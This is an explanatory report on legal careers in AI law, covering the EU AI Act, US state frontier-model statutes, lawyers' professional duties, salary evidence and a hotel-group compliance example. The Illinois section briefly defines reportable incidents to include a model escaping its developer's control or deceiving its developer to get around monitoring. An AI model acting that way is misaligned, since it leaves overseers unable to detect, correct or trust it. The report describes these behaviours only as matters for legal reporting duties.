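# Legal careers in AI governance, liability and compliance

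## What do lawyers working on AI do, and which laws create their work?

Lawyers who work on artificial intelligence (AI) advise companies on the rules for building, selling and using AI systems, help write those rules, or investigate and sue companies under them. The specialty grew out of technology, privacy and copyright practice after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of its statutes and court cases come from the United States and the European Union, and a rule in one often has no counterpart in the other.

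Many other lawyers use AI as a tool but still practise in their usual field, such as a property lawyer who has a chatbot summarise a lease or a litigator who uses software to sort a million emails. The phrase "AI lawyer" can refer to them or to lawyers who work on the rules for AI, but only work on the rules affects how companies build and deploy AI.

Compliance lawyers, who usually work inside a company, find out which AI systems it runs and check that each complies with the law. Law firms advise many companies, draft their contracts and represent them before regulators. Litigators argue lawsuits, for example over books that a developer copied to train a model or a death that a family blames on a chatbot. Enforcement lawyers bring cases on the public's behalf for a European regulator or a US state attorney general (the state's chief legal officer, who can investigate and sue companies).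 Drafters turn policy into bills, regulations and codes of practice. Legal scholars study questions that no court has decided, such as who should pay if an AI system causes a catastrophe. The largest developers employ whole legal departments, and small groups of lawyers specialise in whistleblowers or export controls.

### Older law, contracts and trade controls

Much of this work arises under laws that contain no mention of AI. In April 2023 several US agencies, including the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." Charkoudian and Tene, in *AI law 101*, conclude from this that "every law is AI law". That conclusion suits their business, since both are partners at Goodwin Procter, a large firm with departments for most kinds of law, but their examples support it.

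Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, lets injured people claim damages, and one branch of it, product liability, makes manufacturers and sellers liable for injuries caused by defective products. Copyright law determines whether a developer may copy books and pictures to train a model. Privacy law limits what personal data may go into a training set or a prompt. Consumer protection law lets a regulator pursue a company for false claims about what its product does. Discrimination law still applies when an employer or a bank uses software to make decisions, and the US consumer finance regulator has told lenders that they must give an applicant an accurate, individual explanation when an AI system turns down a loan.

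Contracts create at least as much daily work as statutes for many of these lawyers. When one company buys another whose main asset is an AI model, the buyer's lawyers ask the seller to confirm how it gathered its training data, whether it respected other people's rights in that data and how it checks for bias. Licences set out who pays if the model leaks a secret or gives a harmful answer. Charkoudian and Tene reported, about two years after ChatGPT's release, that lawyers had no standard wording for such promises and were writing it deal by deal. Contracts also extend legal duties to companies the statutes don't cover, because a company that is legally responsible for a hiring tool will want documents and guarantees from its maker.

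Trade controls supply a narrower stream of work, chiefly over US licences for exporting advanced AI chips.

### The EU AI Act

The broadest statute written for AI is the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It puts duties on the *provider*, which places an AI system on the market, and lighter duties on the *deployer*, which uses the system in its own work. If a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

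The Act has 113 articles in thirteen chapters, and Chapters II to V contain most of what companies must do. Chapter II bans certain practices. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work or school, and the mass scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Chapter III covers *high-risk systems*, which carry the heaviest duties. Chapter IV covers transparency, requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI and deepfakes to carry labels. Chapter V covers *general-purpose AI models*, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The later chapters set up test environments, supervising authorities and penalties. The Act does not regulate most everyday AI, which falls outside these categories.

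A system can be high-risk either because it is a safety component in a product that EU law already regulates, as in robot-assisted surgery, or because it has a use that the Act lists as sensitive, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or rating credit. General-purpose models have separate rules because no one can list their uses in advance. Their providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks including cyberattacks and loss of human control, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported.

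The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules and added the ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to the Official Journal, where EU law is published, the European Parliament and the Council signed the regulation on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline by its research service, gives 29 May 2026 as the adoption date, but Parliament did not vote until 16 June. The revised timetable follows.

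| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, at first without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application: most remaining rules, including transparency, and enforcement against providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; machine-readable marking by content generators that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
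| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The delay happened because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. A provider that follows a "harmonised standard", a technical specification that the EU has formally recognised, is legally presumed to comply. The bodies responsible for the high-risk standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026, according to the European Parliament, they had published one, on quality management. Lawyers therefore have to advise from the text of the Act, with little technical detail to guide them. Providers of general-purpose models have a code of practice, but following it does not give them the same presumption.

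Some of the amendments raise new legal questions. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 may therefore have far fewer obligations than an identical one released in January 2028, and someone will have to decide which software updates count as significant. The new definition of "safety component" also depends on the purpose the provider assigns to the system and excludes software that only adds convenience or efficiency, so how a company describes its product now helps to decide whether the heaviest duties apply.

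Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismissed the changes as "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only gained time, since she considers the duties on high-risk systems still excessive. The text supports her main point, because it delays the duties for listed uses by sixteen months but keeps most of them, so most of the compliance work must still be done.

### The state frontier laws

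The United States has no federal statute like the AI Act, but three states have passed laws aimed at *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California passed the first, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

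All three laws use the same size threshold, a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred million billion billion). They put further duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York and California entries below draw on Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* and Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The Illinois entries draw on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in its engrossed form, the version that one chamber passes to the other.

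| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds |
| What they publish | Safety framework (large developers); report on each new model | Risk-management documents, including a large developer's safety framework | Safety framework and audit summary (large developers); report on each new model |
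| What they report, and how fast | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours; large developers also send regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

How much work these laws create depends on their definitions, and Illinois sets a high threshold. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. "Critical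 safety incidents" include harm from such a risk, as well as loss of control of a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that make it work) if someone dies or is hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, even if nobody is hurt, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.

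In Illinois, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework. The company chooses its commitments, but the state can then enforce them, so an in-house lawyer needs to draft each sentence with the attorney general in mind. Vague commitments reduce the company's legal risk but give the public less information.

The penalties are small for these companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a developer first counts as large, and in the engrossed text the penalty clause covers only large developers. Under the New York and Illinois laws, the attorney general can sue but private citizens cannot. New York has also given its financial regulator an office to oversee developers. The laws mainly supply information. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends that choice on the ground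 that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring large developers to pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which the law will bind, supported the bill. The California and Illinois laws also protect employees who report dangers, but New York's does not.

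These few statutes may cover most of the American frontier AI industry. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers release the same models nationwide and have little reason to run a separate safety process for each state.

### Federal attempts to override state law

Whether that standard lasts depends on *pre-emption*, the constitutional principle that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no statute pre-empting the state AI laws, which were still in effect or due to take effect.

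The attempts so far have come mainly from the executive branch. President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC sought comment on a policy statement that said federal law already overrides some state laws by implication, and applied this theory to a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, answered that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel state law, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC has the stronger argument on the order, because a president can direct federal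 lawyers to sue, but a state statute stands until a court or Congress displaces it. The FTC's theory is harder to dismiss, since courts sometimes find such implied overrides, but no court had ruled on it by late November.

Legal pressure can help change a law without a court ruling. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's act, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced it with a milder law based on notices to the public. The suits may not have been the reason, but companies that had prepared for the original act had to prepare for the new one.

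Congress has moved more slowly. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The California, New York and Illinois laws cover the same subjects, so the bill's effect depends heavily on whether "new" exempts duties that states have already enacted. In November Trahan called instead for a federal floor, which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves that version's prospects there. Someone would still have to decide which state laws count as stricter, and litigation over that question could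 last years. The Illinois bill lets developers comply through equivalent federal rules once the state has recognised them.

### Whose lawyer, and whose secrets

When a company fails to meet its statutory obligations, professional rules determine what a lawyer may do about it. In the United States, each state sets these rules, mostly following the American Bar Association's Model Rules.

An *in-house counsel* is a lawyer on the staff of the organisation they advise, and the *general counsel* usually heads the legal department. The client is the organisation, not the chief executive or any other manager, even though managers give the instructions and decide on promotions. Under Model Rule 1.13, a lawyer who knows that an officer is breaking the law in a way likely to cause the company substantial injury must ordinarily take the matter to someone higher, if necessary the board. If the board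 will not act on a clear violation, the rule allows the lawyer to disclose information outside the company, but only as much as needed to protect the company from that injury. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, did not adopt the part of the rule that allows outside disclosure.

The rule covers breaches of law and of duties owed to the company. It does not apply to a decision that is dangerous but lawful, where the lawyer advises and the managers decide. The frontier laws impose modest fines, but they also bring more conduct under the rule. Once a state makes it unlawful for a developer to ignore its own safety framework, skipping a safety test can break the law, and a lawyer who learns of it may have a duty to report it to more senior people in the company.

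The duty of *confidentiality* bars lawyers from revealing what they learn while representing a client, even after they leave the job. The Model Rules permit but do not require disclosure to prevent reasonably certain death or serious bodily harm. California permits it only to prevent criminal acts likely to cause death or such harm. A lawyer who leaves an AI developer over serious concerns is therefore much less free to speak than an engineer who does the same.

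Separately, the evidence rule of *attorney-client privilege* keeps confidential legal advice out of court and away from opponents. When the client is a company, the privilege belongs to the company, so an employee who confides in the general counsel cannot stop the company from later revealing the conversation. The privilege does not protect the underlying facts, or advice the client sought in order to commit a crime or fraud. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that in-house lawyers' advice has no such protection in the European Commission's competition investigations. The AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, is part of the Commission, so a cautious provider will take its most sensitive questions to an outside firm.

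*Conflicts of interest* restrict whom outside firms can represent. They arise when a duty to one current or former client limits what a lawyer can do for another. In the United States, a firm that advises a developer on export licences cannot sue that developer for someone else, even over an unrelated matter, unless both clients consent. The bar normally extends to every lawyer in the firm, so a large firm that takes on a major AI developer in effect gives up cases against it. A lawyer who changes employers cannot act against a former client in a substantially related matter without that client's consent.

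Privilege matters most in *discovery*, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. A company must normally hand over an engineer's message that a model failed a safety test, even if a lawyer was copied in, but it can normally withhold a lawyer's memo on whether the failure creates liability. Courts in most of continental Europe order far less disclosure, although the amended AI Act gives some companies under investigation by the AI Office a right to see the Office's file, except for its internal documents.

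## Which legal specialties are in demand, and what do they pay?

Official labour statistics do not count AI lawyers separately. The evidence comes from job advertisements, commercial databases of lawyers' job changes, and surveys by professional associations. Many of the organisations that publish it sell training, software or recruitment services, so they gain from reports of a shortage of such lawyers.

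### AI governance and privacy

The field with the most survey evidence is *AI governance*, the work of deciding how an organisation may build or use AI and checking that staff comply. It overlaps heavily with privacy. In March and April 2025 the IAPP, the main professional association in privacy, surveyed more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries about their pay. Its *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025), the latest edition, gives an average base salary of $190,000 for legal and compliance staff in AI governance. Median pay was $123,000 for respondents who worked only on privacy, $151,800 for those who worked only on AI governance and $169,700 for those who did both.

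The figure for AI governance alone is unreliable. According to Captain Compliance's *IAPP Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, a vendor's summary of the survey, 36 per cent of respondents had AI duties and 98 per cent of those also worked on privacy. That would leave about a dozen people who worked only on AI governance. Location affects pay more than specialty does, since the IAPP reports median base pay of $190,000 in North America and $112,000 in Europe.

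People with the IAPP's AI governance certificate earned 26 per cent more than people with no certificate. The IAPP, which sells the certificate, warns that its survey results do not necessarily prove cause and effect. Senior people in well-funded teams are more likely to have an employer who pays for training, which could account for much of the gap. At least 77 per cent of respondents held an IAPP certificate, so the survey mostly describes people already in the field who had bought the association's training.

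British figures show no premium for lawyers who specialise in AI. The recruiter Barclay Simpson (2026) lists the same central London range for AI counsel and privacy counsel, £100,000 to £150,000, and across the UK the AI range starts £10,000 lower. AI governance managers, however, earn £100,000 to £130,000 in central London, compared with £80,000 to £120,000 for privacy managers. The firm also says privacy salaries have been flat since 2023, although privacy staff often got a rise when their employer added AI to their duties.

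Evidence on vacancies is weaker than headlines about a shortage imply. The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), published with the governance software company Credo AI, draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries. AI governance work was under way at 77 per cent of their organisations. Only 10 of 671 respondents (1.5 per cent) expected to need no additional AI governance staff in the next 12 months, which the report treats as a sign that few are satisfied with their staffing. On average, respondents expected to need 9.8 people.

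Yet only 8 per cent were recruiting an AI governance professional at the time. Money explains part of the difference, because 64 per cent called their governance budget insufficient. Among organisations with governance budgets above $5 million, 38 per cent were recruiting. Many organisations also give the work to existing staff instead of recruiting. The report found no indication that teams would grow significantly in 2025. The 77 per cent figure probably overstates how common the work is, since a company with nobody working on privacy or governance is unlikely to answer an IAPP survey.

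Privacy teams may even be shrinking. ISACA, an association for technology audit and governance staff, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its 2026 report and found a median team of five, down from eight a year earlier. A change in who answered could explain some of that fall. Shortages were worse in technical posts than in legal and compliance ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Data Privacy Teams Face Staffing Shortages and Budget Constraints, ISACA Warns*. Together, the surveys give clearer evidence that employers are adding AI to existing privacy jobs than that they are creating new jobs for lawyers.

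### What the developers advertise

The leading developers pay far more, and they want experienced lawyers. OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance* pays $330,000 to $366,000 plus equity. The job requires at least ten years' experience and involves turning statutes such as the EU AI Act and the UK's Online Safety Act into requirements that engineers can follow. Anthropic's *Regulatory Counsel, AI Regulation* pays $335,000 to $385,000 for work on the safety frameworks, model documentation and incident reports that the state frontier laws require. Anthropic prefers candidates with eight to twelve years in regulatory law, and experience with California's SB 53 counts in their favour.

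Anthropic also recruits for a role that combines law and AI research, *Member of Staff, AI & Rule of Law*, which pays $295,000 to $345,000. The researcher develops tests of whether AI systems respect constitutional norms and due process, looks for ways AI could weaken courts, legislatures or elections, and maps unsettled questions of liability. Candidates need deep expertise in AI, along with either a doctorate-level degree in law, political science or a similar field or senior experience in government. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a jobs site, lists an engineering role in the same area, Anthropic's "Research Engineer, Rule of Law", at $320,000 to $485,000. A lawyer who can also build and test models can compete for that role, whose maximum salary is $140,000 higher.

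### Lawyers who leave large firms for AI companies

Law360's *BigLaw Talent Flows To AI Firms, Often Beyond Legal* (September 2026) reported that dozens of lawyers had left top firms for AI companies, often for work outside law. The count comes from Firm Prospects, which compiles data on lawyers' careers from public sources and sells it. Firm Prospects recorded 15,988 moves into and out of the Am Law 200, the 200 US law firms with the highest revenue, in the first half of 2026. LawFuel's *Harvey Comes Calling As BigLaw Associates Trade the Billable Hour* (2026) noted that only 46 of those moves, about 0.3 per cent, were to AI companies.

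Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, hired 22 of the 46 lawyers, and its competitor Legora hired five. Anthropic hired eight and OpenAI five. Forty of the lawyers had been associates, who are employed by a firm and rank below partner. Fifteen became "legal engineers", and the rest went into research, sales and strategy. According to LawFuel, they build and sell products that their old firms then license, and do not advise anyone on legal risk.

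The study therefore provides little evidence about demand for lawyers who work on the rules for AI. It also doesn't count anyone a developer hires from a government agency, a smaller firm or another company's legal department, where many lawyers with ten years' experience work.

### Ranking the specialties

The ranking below reflects the strength of the evidence for demand, not pay or the number of jobs. Privacy, grouped with AI governance, comes first because several large surveys cover it, though they disagree about whether teams are growing. Developers also hire privacy lawyers, as OpenAI's *Counsel, Privacy* (2026) shows.

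Product counsel advise engineers and managers while a product is in development. They rank second in demand, alongside the regulatory lawyers described above, because both leading developers have advertised several such posts, including OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, AI Product (Enterprise/API)* and Anthropic's *Product Counsel, Claude Platform*.

Litigation led all specialties in hiring between large US firms in 2025, according to *Lateral Hiring Market*, from the recruiting site Forward Lateral. That ranking covers every kind of lawsuit, so it doesn't show how much of the demand for litigators comes from AI. OpenAI's job posting *Senior Counsel, Litigation & Regulatory* (2026) is more direct evidence of AI-related demand.

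The evidence for intellectual property is mostly anecdotal. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Startups Have These Copyright Lawyers on Speed Dial* describes dozens of lawyers defending AI companies in copyright cases, and names six from Durie Tangri who now work in-house at OpenAI, Google, Meta or Amazon. Anthropic has also advertised for a lawyer (*Frontier Counsel*) to advise its researchers on which data they may acquire and use.

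The last three places are each based on one or two advertisements, and a few more postings could reverse their order. OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, Employment (AI Enablement)* (2026) involves advising on automation, but OpenAI attributes the vacancy to a "growing volume" of employment work as the company expands, which any fast-growing business would have. Anthropic has also advertised for an employment lawyer. OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, Sanctions and Trade Compliance* covers trade controls, and its *Counsel, Corporate* covers securities law and capital markets.

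| Rank | Specialty | Main evidence | Advertised base pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Privacy and AI governance | Surveys | OpenAI $248,000–275,000 |
| 2 | Product and regulatory counsel | Job advertisements | OpenAI $330,000–366,000; Anthropic $265,000–320,000 (product) and $335,000–385,000 (regulatory) |
| 3 | Litigation | Counts of moves in all litigation; one advertisement | OpenAI $330,000 |
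| 4 | Intellectual property | Anecdote; one advertisement | Anthropic $265,000–320,000 |
| 5 | Employment | Job advertisements | OpenAI $297,000–330,000; Anthropic $265,000–320,000 |
| 6 | Trade controls | One advertisement | OpenAI $297,000–330,000 |
| 7 | Securities | One advertisement | OpenAI $248,000–275,000 |

Some of the pay differences come from seniority, since OpenAI's privacy and corporate posts are for "counsel" and most of the others are for "senior counsel". Salaries reflect how scarce a skill is and how much money the company could lose without it, rather than how much the job reduces the risk from AI. OpenAI, for example, offers the same range to a lawyer who screens customers against sanctions lists and to one who advises on employment disputes. Anthropic offers $335,000 to $385,000 to a lawyer who handles regulators' investigations of the company, more than it offers the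 researcher who studies AI's effects on democratic institutions.

### What AI does to lawyers' own jobs

While developers compete for experienced lawyers, large firms are hiring fewer new graduates. US firms with more than 500 lawyers took on 6,588 from the class of 2025, 538 (about 7.5 per cent) fewer than the year before. LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) reports that fall alongside law firms' efforts to recruit technologists. Cooley, a large law firm, was recruiting for 14 technical posts at a new AI subsidiary, and Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins and others were looking for similar staff.

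AI is a plausible cause of the fall, but the timing suggests it isn't the main one. Large US firms choose most of their graduates through summer programmes a year or more before the jobs start, so the 2025 figures mostly reflect decisions from 2023 and 2024, when AI tools were much weaker. Graduates as a group also did well. NALP's *Employment for the Class of 2025* (2026), from the US association for legal careers staff, found that the number of legal jobs fell by more than 2,700, while the class shrank by slightly more. The LSAC, which runs the US law school admission test, calls the causes of the fall at large firms "much more nuanced".

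Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) reported that the international law firm Clifford Chance gave increased use of AI as a reason for cutting jobs in 2025. In Britain, advertised vacancies for paralegals, who do routine legal work without a lawyer's qualification, have dropped by more than 60 per cent since 2023, according to The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026). The number of qualified solicitors kept growing over the same period. This pattern is consistent with AI replacing the simplest tasks first, though a weak economy can also affect support staff before lawyers.

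By contrast, *AI has boosted recruitment in legal professions worldwide* (So, 2026) reports a survey for Relativity, which sells software to legal teams. In it, 24.2 per cent of respondents said AI had increased hiring at their organisation and 9.2 per cent said it had reduced it. Most respondents (57.9 per cent) saw no effect, which the headline leaves out. The market research company IDC surveyed 700 people in some 20 countries between April and October 2026.

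These results are compatible because they measure different things. Relativity's respondents included paralegals, technologists and IT staff, so the hiring they reported may have been of engineers. The survey also counted answers, not jobs, so a company that hired one extra technologist weighs as much as a law firm that hired fifty fewer graduates. Cooley's search for engineers would count as extra recruitment because of AI even if the firm also hired fewer graduates.

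Large firms are also still hiring experienced lawyers. *Legal Hiring Remained Resilient Throughout Q2* (2026), from the legal software company SurePoint, reports that Am Law 200 firms posted 31.3 per cent more new jobs in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Experienced associates made up 51 per cent of those firms' associate hires in 2025, partly because firms wanted people who had worked with AI, according to The Global Legal Post's *Demand for AI experience drives lateral associate hiring increase, study finds*. But this was the third time in five years that experienced associates had outnumbered new graduates, so the preference for them is not new.

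This makes the first job the hardest one to get. The developers' senior posts require experience that a graduate can get only from another employer, and the largest firms, which supply much of that experience, have fewer places. Those places still pay very well. NALP (2026) reports median starting pay of $225,000 at firms with more than 500 lawyers, compared with $84,000 at firms with ten or fewer. The higher figure exceeds the IAPP's worldwide average for legal and compliance staff in AI governance. Starting in public service is also difficult, because federal government and public interest employers sharply cut their hiring of the class of 2025, according to NALP's *Jobs & JDs* (2026).

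## What do compliance lawyers do at companies that use AI?

Compliance lawyers at companies that use AI deal with the company's own conduct, such as which systems it runs, who supervises them and what records it keeps. Most of these companies buy their AI from someone else, and their lawyers have no influence over how developers train the models. The EU AI Act sets the most detailed duties, so much of the work follows its structure, even at companies located outside the EU.

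An imaginary hotel group has staff in Lisbon and New York City. It buys a tool that reads CVs, scores applicants and ranks them for its recruiters. A year later, the group renames the tool and puts its own logo on it.

### Finding and classifying the systems

The lawyer starts with an inventory, asking each department which AI systems it uses and checking the answers against purchasing records, because AI often arrives as a new feature in software the company already has. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, advises looking for unclassified systems that staff treat as ordinary software. The hotel group's ranking tool might appear only as a line in the personnel department's budget.

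The lawyer then decides whether the company is the provider or the deployer of each system. The hotel group is at first only a deployer, because it uses a finished product under the vendor's name.

Lawyers next determine the risk class of each system in the inventory. The European Commission expected only 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems to be high-risk, according to CEPS (2021), a think tank that worked on the Commission's cost study, so most of the inventory should need little further work. However, recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply that list, with examples that lawyers can compare with their own systems.

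In those examples, the European Commission treats a ranking tool as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are still a primary input to the decision. The heavy duties don't apply to a tool that only schedules interviews or only files CVs in a searchable database. Software that assigns work to a law firm's associates by scoring their billing hours and responsiveness to emails is high-risk, so some lawyers may have a high-risk system in their own office.

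American companies can easily misjudge this step. *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, a note for employers from the law firm Faegre Drinker, warns that background-check scores, targeted job advertisements and shift-scheduling software may seem routine in the United States but count as high-risk in the EU. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires an independent bias audit every year, but it applies only if the tool's output carries more weight than any other factor or overrides human judgement. Real human review can therefore exempt the hotel group's tool from the New York law, even if the EU law still covers it.

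### Preparing to use the tool

The lawyer then assesses how the tool could harm applicants. The hotel group would do this through the impact assessment that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires for risky uses of personal data. The lawyer records what data goes into the tool, who might be unfairly denied a job because of it and what would make that less likely. The AI Act also requires an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, but that duty falls mainly on public bodies.

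Testing for bias creates its own legal problem. To check whether the tool marks down applicants from ethnic minorities, the company needs data on applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR generally prohibits it from processing. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) now lets deployers process this data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. In the United States, many employers already collect data on race and sex, and New York's audit depends on it. The lawyer may therefore approve a test in New York that needs a separate written justification in Lisbon.

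The lawyer then negotiates the contract, because a deployer can't meet most of its duties without the vendor's help. The hotel group needs clear instructions for use, access to the tool's logs, the results of the vendor's bias tests and warning before the vendor changes the underlying model. It will also want the vendor to pay if a defect in the tool leads to a claim. A large buyer can insist on these terms, but a small one often has to accept the vendor's standard contract or go elsewhere.

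The company must also arrange human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 26*, an annotated copy of the deployer's duties, requires the overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority. A recruiter with an hour to review 400 ranked applicants has no real chance to disagree with the tool, so the lawyer has to ask about workloads as well as job titles. The hotel group must tell applicants that it uses the tool. If it will also use the tool to rank employees for internal posts, it must tell them and their representatives beforehand.

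### Records, incidents and complaints

Once the tool is running, Article 26 requires the hotel group to keep its logs for at least six months. That is too short for New York, where an applicant usually has 300 days to file a federal discrimination charge and federal rules require employers to keep hiring records for a year. But the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, so the lawyer may set different retention periods for the two offices.

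If a recruiter notices that no applicant over 55 has reached the top of the list since spring, the lawyer has to decide quickly, often with incomplete data, whether the pattern comes from the tool, the applicants or chance. If the company has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must tell the vendor and the supervising authority without undue delay and stop using the tool. If it identifies a "serious incident", it must tell the vendor immediately and then the authority. The Act's definition includes breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so it can cover age discrimination. Rejected applicants may also complain, and the Act entitles them to an explanation of the tool's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

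Companies may neglect this stage. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article by a practitioner who helps deployers prepare, describes teams that spend weeks debating whether they are providers or deployers and then stop, so they have no evidence of how anyone uses or monitors the system. This is one adviser's experience, and advisers benefit when companies feel unprepared, but the failure is plausible because a classification memo is much easier to finish than a year of monitoring.

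### How a logo turns a deployer into a provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, anyone who puts their name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market becomes its provider, even if they don't sell it or change its code. When the hotel group rebrands its ranking tool, it takes over the vendor's role as provider of that system. It also remains a deployer, because its recruiters still use the tool. RTR's *Provider obligations*, guidance from an Austrian regulator, confirms that one organisation can hold several roles.

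The provider's duties below come from Article 16 of the AI Act and the provisions it refers to, as they appear in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| | Under the vendor's name | Extra duties under the hotel group's name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Check the input data it controls | Check the data used to train and test the tool |
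| Risk | Monitor the tool in use | Run a risk management process for the tool's whole life |
| Documents | Follow the vendor's instructions; keep logs | Hold technical documentation for ten years; supply instructions for use |
| Oversight | Assign competent staff | Make sure the design allows people to oversee the tool |
| Approval | None | Assess conformity, sign a declaration, add the CE mark and register the tool |
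| Organisation | None | Run a quality management system |
| Serious incidents | Tell the vendor and the authority | Investigate, report and correct the fault |

For hiring tools, the provider does the conformity assessment without an outside body, so the hotel group would have to certify a system it did not build and may not understand.

The amended Article 25 helps the hotel group by requiring the original vendor to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the tool fails, and give targeted access for testing. Under the same article, the rebranding rule does not affect contracts that allocate the obligations differently. A lawyer would use that wording to leave as much of the work as possible to the vendor. It is less clear whether such a contract protects the hotel group from a regulator or only lets it recover its costs afterwards,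 so the safest advice may be to leave the vendor's name on the tool.

A company can also become a provider by changing an AI system's purpose to a high-risk one, even without rebranding it. If the hotel group set up a general chatbot to screen CVs, for example, it would become the provider of the resulting system. If the chatbot's vendor had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, the vendor would not have to give the hotel group documentation or technical access. This rule may apply to more companies than the logo rule, because a personnel manager can repurpose a chatbot in an afternoon without telling the legal department.

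In New York the logo makes little difference, because US discrimination law applies to the employer whoever made or branded the software.

The rules for listed high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027. By then the hotel group needs trained overseers, a log policy, notices for applicants and a procedure for incidents. If it has rebranded the tool, it must also have everything in the right-hand column ready. The exemption for systems already on the market may spare it much of this, but the Act does not make clear whether rebranding an existing tool ends the exemption. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on responsibilities between suppliers and on substantial modification.

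### What compliance costs

In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 per high-risk system and verifying compliance another €3,000 to €7,500. It put recurring costs, mainly for human oversight, at €5,000 to €8,000. The hotel group would pay the recurring costs anyway, so on these figures the logo adds €9,000 to €14,500.

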